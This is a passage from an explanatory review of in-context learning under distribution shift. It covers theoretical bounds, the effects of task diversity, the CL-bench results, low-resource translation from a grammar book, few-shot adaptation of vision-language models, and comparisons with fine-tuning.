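The constant C depends on how sharply the model's predictions and the loss can change. C is large if the predictions change too much in response to the context. A model that does not use its context has a smaller C but may be equally bad on both sets of tasks. The result is only an upper limit, so a distant set of tasks may still be easy.

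The full limit for a new set of tasks also contains a term that shrinks as k^(−1/D), where k is the number of examples in the prompt and D is the total number of input and output dimensions. With ten inputs and one output, going from 10 to 100 examples reduces this term by only 19%. More pretraining does not reduce it. The term is pessimistic for simple tasks because the theory allows for very irregular ones.

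Ma and colleagues prove a much more favourable result. They pretrain a transformer on a mixture of regression tasks, some with smooth functions and some with rougher ones. In a new task with n examples, the error falls at least as fast as

n^(−2β/(2β + d))

where β is the smoothness of the function and d is the number of inputs. With five inputs, ten times as many examples cut this limit by a factor of 2.8 if β is 2, and by 4.1 if β is 4. The prompt does not state the smoothness, so the transformer has to adapt to it from the examples. The same rate holds for every test distribution within a fixed distance of the pretraining tasks of that smoothness. Even a method designed with full knowledge of the test distribution could not achieve a faster rate.

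Ma and colleagues tested this with a 24-layer transformer and 30 examples per prompt. The model's errors on functions from a shifted distribution stayed close to its errors without a shift.

This seems to contradict the results for linear attention, but the assumptions are different in three ways:

- **Overlap.** The guarantee from Ma and colleagues covers only tasks with some probability in pretraining. Their inputs also come from the same distribution in pretraining and use. The doubled inputs in the opening example would violate this condition.
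- **Size of the model.** A larger transformer and more pretraining data can make the part of the error that depends on the shift as small as desired. A single linear layer is too simple for this, so its error from the shift remains.
- **Size of the shift.** The required model and pretraining data grow with the shift, so the theorem does not promise that one particular model withstands every shift.

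Ma and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning may still help when the model is too small, it was pretrained on too little data, the shift is large, or the tasks fall outside the pretraining distribution.

### How many tasks, and how different

Experiments show that whether a model can handle tasks it did not see in pretraining depends on how many distinct tasks pretraining included. If it could handle only the exact tasks it had seen, the need for overlap with pretraining would be a severe restriction.

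*Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (2023) trained transformers on linear regression, keeping the total number of sequences fixed and varying the number of tasks, each defined by a weight vector. With up to about 64 tasks, the models predicted as if no other tasks existed and could not solve new ones. Above about 2,900 tasks, they learned much like a model that saw a new task in every sequence. Predicting as if only the pretraining tasks exist is the ideal Bayesian strategy for a finite set of tasks, so a model has to depart from it to solve new ones.

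*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) found the same change from memorising to generalising in several settings, including linear regression and predicting draws from an urn of coloured balls. The threshold varies widely. In the Markov-chain networks described earlier, it was about 94 tables.

These experiments draw the new tasks from the same distribution as the old ones. Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, instead left a region of tasks out of pretraining. Each task was a ten-dimensional weight vector of length 1, so the tasks formed the surface of a sphere. Pretraining used only vectors within a chosen angle of a fixed direction, and the test used vectors from the whole sphere. Each prompt held 50 examples.

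With a training angle below about 120°, the transformers did well inside the training region and worse outside it. Above 120°, they did equally well everywhere, even on tasks pointing almost opposite to the centre of the training region. An ideal Bayesian predictor would fail on those tasks because it can at best pick the nearest task inside the region. Once the training angle reached 45°, the transformers beat that predictor on the far side, so imitating it imperfectly was an advantage there.

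The threshold was near 120° in both ten and three dimensions. In ten dimensions, the region within 120° of a direction covers 94% of the sphere's surface, so the transformers had to extrapolate to only the remaining 6%. In three dimensions, that region covers 75%. The 45° region covers less than 1% of the surface in ten dimensions, but the models trained on it showed some ability outside it.

Goddard and colleagues also varied the number of tasks and the training angle together, across 480 models. With few tasks, the models fitted only the tasks they had seen. With more tasks but a narrow angle, they could learn new tasks only from the same region. To learn tasks from outside that region, they needed both many tasks and a wide angle. The angle threshold was the same with 2, 3 or 10 layers, but label noise shifted it to about 135°.

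The specialised models' one advantage was that they needed fewer examples than least squares inside their own region, because pretraining had already narrowed the range of likely answers. A hospital that expects every new scanner to resemble the old ones might prefer a specialised model.

The general models also had limits. They were trained on weight vectors of length 1 and handled shorter vectors perfectly, but Goddard and colleagues do not report the same for longer ones. They also point to other experiments in which transformers failed when the test tasks were perpendicular to all the pretraining tasks.

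Perpendicular tasks are hard because pretraining never used their direction (last row of the table above). A task can be new without using a new direction. If pretraining contains only tasks along the first or second axis, a task on the diagonal between them has zero probability but uses only directions that pretraining covered. A single linear layer would handle it well, because the layer's weights depend on the covariance of the pretraining tasks, not on which exact tasks occurred.

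*The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026) develops a theory for tasks that lie in low-dimensional subspaces. In this theory, pretraining on varied subspaces allows transfer to regions that had zero probability in pretraining. Variety also speeds up training, because the model first learns what the tasks have in common and then quickly learns how they differ. Experiments with transformers such as GPT-2 agreed with both predictions.

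### Choosing among familiar functions

All the tasks in Goddard and colleagues' main experiment were linear, both inside and outside the training region. A harder test is to give the model a different kind of function.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Can In-context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-distribution Tasks?*, trained three small transformers from scratch, one only on linear functions, one on functions that square each input before combining them, and one on functions computed by small neural networks. They then gave each transformer examples of the other two kinds of function.

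Given enough examples, each transformer's error approached that of a model from its pretraining class fitted to the same examples by gradient descent. The transformer pretrained on linear functions, for instance, fitted the best linear function to data that were not linear. Suppose the examples are (1, 1), (2, 4) and (3, 9), from the rule y = x². The best line through the origin has a slope of 36/14, or about 2.6, so it predicts 10.3 for an input of 4, where the answer is 16. More examples would determine the best line more precisely, but it would still be straight.

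The transformers trained on linear and squared functions made especially large errors when the number of examples equalled the number of inputs (20), which further supports this reading. Fitted linear models have the same weakness, because with as many unknowns as examples the fit follows every irregularity in the data.

*Pretraining Data Mixtures Enable Narrow Model Selection Capabilities in Transformer Models* (2023) found strong evidence that transformers pretrained on several kinds of function can work out from the examples which kind applies, using hardly more examples than a specialised model would. It found only limited evidence that they can go beyond those kinds. Wang and colleagues report that a transformer given an unfamiliar function tends to apply whichever pretrained kind has the lowest error on it.

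A model can use arbitrary labels, such as "foo" and "bar", that it has never seen in that role, but it may still need to have learned the rule for choosing between them during pretraining. Wang and colleagues trained transformers to apply a linear rule to the input and then find the matching label in the prompt. Models trained on many different labels could use entirely new ones. When the researchers replaced the linear rule with a squared one, the models failed, even though the right label was in the prompt.

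Wang and colleagues also tested Llama-3-8B, a 2024 language model with 8 billion weights. They labelled words using random linear rules, each mapping a word's embedding to one of ten labels. The model scored close to chance, which is 10%. It did far better when the same words recurred in the prompt, so that it could copy the earlier answer. A small transformer trained on the random rules learned to solve the task, so the examples contained enough information.

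In a second test, the model had to answer a question, such as giving the opposite of a word, and write the answer backwards. It reversed the word in the question more often than it reversed the answer. Both are unusual in ordinary text, but reversing a given word is probably more common.

These results are consistent with those of Goddard and colleagues if we distinguish new tasks within a familiar class from new classes of task. Varied pretraining let linear learners generalize to linear tasks they had never seen, but Wang and colleagues found that adding more tasks of the same kind did not let their models generalize to a different kind of function.

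### New combinations of known mechanisms

A new combination of familiar parts falls between a familiar class and a new one. *Scaling to Adapt* (Yan, Dong and colleagues, 2026) studies such combinations with world models, which predict what an agent will see after an action. The agent moves on a 17 × 17 grid, and a hidden rule changes what its commands do. One rule rotates every command by 90°, another adds a wind that pushes the agent south, and a third makes the agent bounce off walls.

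The context is a set of up to 256 records, each containing an image of the grid, an action and the image that followed. The frozen model receives these records with a new image and action, and uses attention over the records to predict the result.

Yan and colleagues pretrained the model on nine single rules and tested it on ten pairs of rules it had never seen together, such as a 90° turn with a south wind. Without context, it predicted the agent's next position correctly 31.6% of the time. With 256 records, accuracy rose to 69.3%.

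They then changed the records to find out what the model was using. The table shows accuracy on unseen pairs, in per cent, from a separate run of the experiment.

| Context | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 31.8 |
| 256 records, right rules, same map | 69.1 |
| 256 records, right rules, different map | 69.1 |
| 256 records, wrong rules, same map | 22.0 |
| Right records, each paired with another record's action | 40.2 |
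| One record repeated 256 times | 36.8 |

The map made no difference, and records from the wrong rules were worse than no records. The model was therefore using the link between actions and their results, and a single link was not enough.

More pretraining helped up to a point. The gain from 256 records grew by 34.5 percentage points from the smallest to the largest computing budget. But at high budgets, the prediction error on unseen pairs began to rise while the error on the training rules kept falling. The benefit of the records for steering the agent to a goal also rose and then fell. Longer training on the same nine rules seems to have improved the model's fit to single rules at the expense of combinations.

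In another experiment, Yan and colleagues withheld one setting of a rule at a time from pretraining. The model reached 98.9 to 99.9% on withheld rotations after pretraining on the other ways of rearranging the four directions, but only 67.3% on moves of three squares.

One withheld rule was a gate that blocks sideways moves on even-numbered rows. Pretraining had included the same gate on odd-numbered rows, and similar gates that block columns. With 256 records, accuracy on the 507 test moves that the new gate should have blocked fell from 52.6% to 0.4%, as the model predicted that the agent would pass straight through. Overall accuracy on the new gate rose from 66.8% to 87.3%, which on its own would suggest successful adaptation.

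The blocked moves made up about 12% of the test, so the overall score implies about 99.6% accuracy on the other moves. A model that ignored the gate and assumed ordinary movement would score almost the same. If the records had the same mix of moves as the test, about 30 of the 256 showed the gate stopping the agent. The other records fitted the rule for ordinary movement, which the model knew well and seems to have applied.

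## Language and vision-language models on unfamiliar rules and images

Large language models are pretrained on far more kinds of rules than the grid-world model that missed the gate, so they might handle a new rule better. Researchers test this by writing rules and facts that appear in no training text and putting them in the prompt. The models use much of this material but often overlook part of it. With unfamiliar images, a model may also fail to detect the visual differences that matter.

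### CL-bench

Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built CL-bench, a benchmark of 500 contexts and 1,899 tasks that depend on them. A typical context is a manual, a rule book or a set of measurements. Contexts average about 10,000 tokens, so a model must take in much more than a handful of labelled pairs. Experts spent about 20 hours on each context and its tasks. They invented some of the material, such as the legal system of a fictional country, altered real documents, and took the rest from niche or very recent sources. A model without access to the contexts solved fewer than 1% of the tasks.

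The experts also wrote 31,607 rubrics, which are yes-or-no requirements such as "the response gives the budget stated in Source 1". GPT-5.1, an OpenAI language model, grades each answer against them, and human checkers agreed with more than 90% of its judgements in a sample of 100 answers. An answer solves a task only if it meets every rubric. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved in February 2026. GPT-5.1 was also the best of the ten models tested at that time.

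| Kind of context | Contexts | GPT-5.1 | Average of ten models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist knowledge, such as invented financial products | 190 | 25.3 | 17.9 |
| Rule systems, such as new games or programming languages | 140 | 23.7 | 17.3 |
| Procedures, such as product manuals | 100 | 23.8 | 18.5 |
| Experimental data and simulations | 70 | 18.1 | 11.8 |
| All | 500 | 23.7 | 17.2 |

Models did worst where they had to work out a law from data, which is the closest of the four to learning from examples.

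An answer must meet every rubric to pass, which makes the scores look worse than the answers are. A model that met each of 16 rubrics independently 95% of the time would solve only 44% of its tasks. In one context, the documentation for a fictional drone company, a user wants hazardous cargo delivered in gusting wind and demands a function that would skip the safety checks. Gemini 3 Pro rightly refused to use the function, which doesn't exist, but its alternative plan left out the documented request for airspace clearance, the drone's number and the destination. The answer met two of the four rubrics, so it failed the task.

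### Scores since February 2026

*Ask Before You Answer* (Qi, Hu and colleagues, October 2026) gives 28.1% as the best result on CL-bench, which GPT-5.1 achieved with a prompting method described below. GPT-5.1 dates from 2025, so this figure is a poor guide to what the strongest models of late 2026 can do.

Qi and colleagues tested newer models on a sister benchmark, CL-bench Life, whose 405 tasks use everyday material such as group chats, fitness logs and document histories. The table gives the percentage of tasks each model solved by answering directly and by using Qi and colleagues' method.

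| Model | Direct answer | With the method |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 19.0 | 24.7 |
| Grok 4.7 | 17.5 | 28.4 |
| GPT-6-Luna | 12.1 | 16.5 |
| GLM-5 | 9.9 | 14.3 |

None of these models comes from Anthropic or Google, and scores can rise quickly when a stronger model appears. On a related test of whether AI agents follow long written instructions, *HANDBOOK.md* (2026) reports that the best models in June 2026 passed about 22% of trials. Claude Fable 5, which was released soon afterwards, passed 36.2%.

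### Rules that the question leaves out

Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification*, investigated why models score low on CL-bench. They first tested twelve existing remedies on GPT-5.1, including retrieving relevant passages, reorganising the context and having the model check its own answer. Direct prompting solved 22.55% of tasks, and no remedy beat it by more than one percentage point. The published scores for the remedies are consistent with a sample of 300 tasks, which would give a sampling error of about 2.4 points, so the test could have missed a small gain.

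With direct prompting, GPT-5.1 met 76% of the rubrics. If its errors were spread randomly across rubrics, it would meet all the rubrics in only about 1% of tasks with 16 rubrics, so the errors must cluster in some tasks. In 281 tasks it missed exactly one rubric, and three quarters of those misses concerned a local rule about how to answer.

Suppose a 40,000-token document describes a stream of numbered events, and the user asks the model to log any anomalies. The document requires the log to contain an exact warning phrase if a number is missing. A model that finds the gap but words the warning differently still fails the task.

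Zhong and colleagues classed 55% of all rubrics as local rules of this kind and 23% as factual content, and left the rest unclassified. Only 23% of the local rules could be inferred from the user's question, but 95.5% of all local rules in the benchmark, including those the models followed, were stated or shown somewhere in the task or its context. This may explain why better retrieval helped so little. A search based on the question tends to find passages about its subject and miss a formatting rule many pages away.

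Their own method makes the model look for the rules first:

1. The model reads the task and context and lists the obligations that an answer must satisfy.
2. It writes a draft with this list in the prompt.
3. It checks the draft against each obligation.
4. It repairs whatever the check found.

This raised GPT-5.1's score from 22.55% to 28.14%, Gemini 3 Pro's from 16.1% to 22.3%, and that of the much smaller Qwen3.5-27B from 14.1% to 19.4%. Shuffling the lists between tasks lowered scores below those from direct prompting, so the content of the lists mattered, not just the extra steps.

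The lists covered 94% of the local rules in the rubrics, but most tasks failed. Finding the rules in the context is evidently easier than following all of them at once.

Qi and colleagues found the same weakness in everyday material. In one conversation, a user says they are uncomfortable with chess notation, and two turns later asks which moves they should have played. All four models answered in chess notation. Across the benchmark, direct answers met 81% of the rubrics whose wording largely appeared in the final request, but only 67% of the others.

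The method also asks questions about the context before answering, but most of the gain on GPT-6-Luna came from a simpler change. A fixed set of general instructions, such as to include every qualifying item and to respect later corrections, raised the share of tasks solved from 12.1% to 17.0%. The task-specific questions raised it to 18.8%. Checking and repairing the answer afterwards met slightly more rubrics but solved fewer tasks (16.5%), a difference small enough to be noise.

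### Translating from one grammar book

Most CL-bench contexts state their rules. A grammar book both states rules and illustrates them with translated sentences, so researchers can use it to test whether a model relies on the rules or the sentences.

Tanzer, Suzgun and colleagues (2023), in *A Benchmark for Learning to Translate a New Language from One Grammar Book*, tested language models on Kalamang, a language of Indonesian New Guinea with fewer than 200 speakers and almost no presence on the web. They gave the models a grammar, a word list and a small collection of translated sentences. They scored translations with chrF, which measures on a scale from 0 to 100 how many short character sequences a translation shares with a reference. The best model scored 44.7 from Kalamang into English and 45.8 in the other direction. A person who had learned from the same materials scored 51.6 and 57.0.

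In *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language from One Grammar Book?*, Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024) separated the book's explanations from its example sentences and found that almost all of the improvement came from the examples. The results were much the same for Nepali and Guarani, which were in the models' pretraining data. A fine-tuned conventional translation model also performed as well as the language model with the whole book in its prompt.

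The grammatical information was more useful for tasks about grammar, such as judging whether a sentence is well formed. Examples may help more with translation because a sentence pair supplies vocabulary and word order together, in the form the task requires. An abstract rule about verb endings helps only if the model also recognises the verb and applies the rule while it writes. On CL-bench, models also fail to apply rules they could have listed.

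### Retinal scans and wafer maps

Images add a difficulty mostly absent from text, because a vision-language model receives a picture only through its image encoder. *CLBench-V* applies the idea of CL-bench to prompts with images, and the best of six recent models scored 0.28 out of 1.

In *Inductive Visual Logic for Few-Shot Out-Of-Distribution Adaptation in VLMs*, Chen, Ho and colleagues (2026) compared ways of using the same few labelled images from specialised domains. One collection holds cross-sectional scans of the retina, and another holds wafer maps, diagrams showing which chips on a silicon wafer are faulty. Engineers sort these maps by the pattern of the faults.

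Their own method writes down visual rules and changes no weights:

1. The model describes each labelled image twice, once using whatever it knows of the domain and once in plain terms such as colour, texture and shape.
2. The method groups similar descriptions and stores a list of visual traits for each class.
3. For a new image, it picks the traits that match best and the parts of the image where they appear.
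4. The model classifies the image with those traits and enlarged crops in its prompt.

The table gives accuracy in per cent for two vision-language models with about 7 billion weights each. Example prompting means placing the labelled images in the context.

| Images and model | Examples per class | Zero-shot | Example prompting | Fine-tuning | Written traits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retina, Qwen2.5-VL | 1 | 14.4 | 13.8 | 14.8 | 20.8 |
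| Retina, Qwen2.5-VL | 8 | 14.4 | 19.5 | 16.0 | 23.2 |
| Wafers, Qwen2.5-VL | 1 | 13.1 | 12.4 | 12.4 | 16.5 |
| Wafers, Qwen2.5-VL | 8 | 13.1 | 14.2 | 15.9 | 18.4 |
| Retina, LLaVA-1.6 | 1 | 10.6 | 11.5 | 34.3 | 33.7 |
| Retina, LLaVA-1.6 | 8 | 10.6 | 17.5 | 35.2 | 31.3 |
| Wafers, LLaVA-1.6 | 1 | 10.3 | 10.7 | 12.1 | 17.2 |
| Wafers, LLaVA-1.6 | 8 | 10.3 | 12.2 | 12.8 | 19.1 |

With one example per class, example prompting stayed within about one point of zero-shot accuracy in every case. Fine-tuning with one example also stayed within one point with Qwen2.5-VL and added only 1.8 points on wafers with LLaVA-1.6. Written traits gave higher but still low scores. Two other methods, one of them Tip-Adapter, scored 12.5% on the retinal scans with Qwen2.5-VL, the accuracy a model would get by always naming the same one of eight equally common classes.

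Chen and colleagues conclude that the encoder lacks the features these tasks need, so that gradient training on a few images cannot succeed. Two of their own results weaken this claim. Fine-tuning LLaVA on one retinal scan per class tripled its accuracy. And with eight scans per class, CoOp, which learns a few input vectors by gradient descent, has a published accuracy of 39.9% with Qwen2.5-VL, far above written traits. (The identical figure appears for CoOp on a different collection with LLaVA, so it may be a copying error.)

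The explanation also has a problem, because the part of the model that writes the descriptions receives the image only through the encoder. If the descriptions help to tell the classes apart, the encoder must have kept some of the information that separates them. In that case, the model lacked, at least in part, a link between those visual details and the class names.

The method fails when the classes do not differ in any trait the model can describe. It can also rely too heavily on one trait. On photographs of transistors, it labeled most defects as bent leads and scored 11.6%, below the zero-shot score of 18.9%.

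### The same images under a different standard

A factory may accept a scratch on one product line and reject it on another. This is a concept shift, as when the same numeric date can mean different days in Britain and the United States.

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Criterion-Conditional In-Context Learning* with photographs of manufactured goods, medical scans and surveillance video. Under a strict standard, any deviation from normal counts as abnormal, while under a lenient standard, only serious problems do. The support set contains one image that is abnormal under both standards, one that is normal under both, and one that is borderline. The researchers prompt the model twice for each query, changing only the label of the borderline image.

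Sensitivity is the share of borderline queries that a model labels correctly under both standards, which requires it to change its answer. Invariance is the share of the remaining queries that it labels correctly both times. Guessing by coin flip would score 25% on each. The table gives both as percentages, and the last row shows a model that the researchers trained further.

| Model | Goods, sensitivity | Goods, invariance | Scans, sensitivity | Scans, invariance |
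|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 29.7 | 82.5 | 9.8 | 34.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 20.0 | 89.0 | 3.4 | 60.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 11.2 | 83.0 | 13.2 | 53.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 13.8 | 39.7 | 8.5 | 31.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, trained on both standards | 68.3 | 74.6 | 83.1 | 50.1 |

Most sensitivity scores are below chance because a model that always gives the same answer to a query scores zero. The untrained models' answers mostly followed the definition of abnormal they already had. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro are old by late-2026 standards, so newer models may do better.

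For the last row, Yang and colleagues trained the model on pairs of prompts in which the same query has different correct answers. The training images showed different kinds of objects or body parts from the test images. The trained model can follow a new support set without further weight changes. Training on manufactured goods alone raised sensitivity on medical scans from 8.5% to 57.1%, but a model trained on still images reached at most 15% on video.

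The researchers then added a third standard of medium strictness, which training had not included. Sensitivity fell from 68.3% to 55.6% on goods and from 83.1% to 64.0% on scans. Some of this drop is due to the stricter measure, which now requires a model to be right under three standards. The model had learned from training that a standard can vary, and it could use the examples to tell which one applied. The regression experiments showed the same dependence on varied pretraining.

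### Which examples, how many and in what order

In the criterion test, the plainly normal and plainly abnormal images have the same labels under both standards, so only the borderline image distinguishes the standards. A user who wants to convey a local standard should therefore include cases near the boundary, although typical cases would give better prototypes.

More examples help some models much more than others. Going from three to nine examples raised GPT-4o's sensitivity on manufactured goods from 29.7% to 59.3%, but Qwen2.5-VL-7B's only from 13.8% to 18.1%. Replacing the images with a text prompt tended to raise invariance but left sensitivity unchanged or lower.

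Adding examples to a prompt can also lower a model's score. Chen and colleagues asked models to name the elemental type of Pokémon, cartoon creatures that often appear online. Qwen2.5-VL scored 47.5% with no examples, 22.0% with one per class and 34.2% with eight. The model had already learned something about Pokémon, and the examples seem to have interfered with its use of that knowledge. A zero-shot test is therefore a necessary baseline for any few-shot prompt.

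The order of the examples matters too, even though it carries no information about most tasks. Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, rearranged the same examples in prompts for GPT-3 and other language models. Some orders gave nearly the best accuracy then known, while others gave accuracy close to chance. An order that worked well for one model did not reliably work well for another. Four examples have 24 possible orders, so a score from one order can be misleading. One source of such effects is the bias towards the most recent label, which Gao and Gao found heads counteracting in Qwen3-4B. Order does not affect a prototype classifier, because it averages the examples.

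If the target domain has no suitable examples, a user can borrow some from another domain. In the first step of Zhong and colleagues' method, solved cases from other tasks show the model what a list of obligations looks like, but the obligations must come from the new context. When Qi and colleagues reused the method on CL-bench Life, they took the examples from the original CL-bench. Averaged over four models, the method solved 18.2% of tasks, compared with 14.6% for direct answers. On GPT-6-Luna, however, it met slightly fewer rubrics than direct answers did. Borrowed examples can therefore show a model how to approach a task, but they are weak evidence about the new domain's rules.

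### In-context learning and fine-tuning on the same information

Comparisons between in-context learning and fine-tuning are often unfair because fine-tuning usually gets more data. In *On the Generalization of Language Models from In-Context Learning and Finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) gave both methods the same information. They made up facts that could not have been in the pretraining data, then either fine-tuned a model on text stating these facts or put the text in its context.

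In-context learning was generally better than fine-tuning at simple deductions from several facts and at reversals, such as inferring that a tovin is lighter than a brell from the statement that a brell is heavier than a tovin. Fine-tuning managed some reversals when the facts formed part of a larger body of connected knowledge. The researchers also combined the two methods by having a model draw inferences from the facts in its context and adding these to the training text, which made fine-tuning generalise better.

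This is probably because ordinary fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce the sentences it sees, and the reversed sentence is not among them. When the facts are in its context, the model can apply reasoning skills from pretraining to them directly, but it must process the facts again for every request.

Fine-tuning can also damage other abilities. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026) measured this on Qwen3-VL-8B, an 8-billion-weight vision-language model. After LoRA fine-tuning for a new image domain, the model's score on a general visual question test fell by 35% of its original value at the setting that worked best for the new domain, and by 56% with a larger LoRA correction. A much smaller correction caused no measurable loss on a different test, which involved finding objects from a description.

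The same study tried soft prompts, which lie between prompting and fine-tuning. A soft prompt consists of one to three extra input vectors that gradient descent fits to the examples. The model's weights stay fixed, so removing the vectors restores the original model. The task was to draw boxes around objects in 20 specialised domains, with ten labelled examples for each. The table gives mean average precision, a score from 0 to 100 that rewards finding the right objects and placing the boxes accurately.

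| Method | All domains | Medical images |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B, class names only | 10.8 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, best automatic search for a text prompt | 12.5 | 0.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, soft prompt | 14.2 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, best LoRA setting | 14.2 | 0.7 |
| Specialist detector, not adapted | 17.3 | 0.4 |
| Specialist detector, fine-tuned | 35.7 | 35.3 |

Soft prompts with about 7,000 trained parameters matched the best LoRA setting, which had 175 million. But on one dataset, a prompt of eight vectors lowered the score from 27.6 to 5.9. On medical images, every method tested for adapting Qwen3-VL-8B failed. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* attributes this to knowledge that the model never acquired and that ten examples cannot supply.

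The last two rows of the table limit that conclusion. The specialist, Grounding DINO, was nearly as bad on medical images before adaptation, with a score of 0.4, but fine-tuning its weights on the same ten examples raised the score to 35.3. So the examples contained enough information for a model built to locate objects to improve. Qwen3-VL-8B may lack the visual features, or it may have trouble turning them into box coordinates, which it has to write out as text. Testing a simple classifier on its frozen embeddings, as in the earlier image experiments, would help distinguish these explanations.
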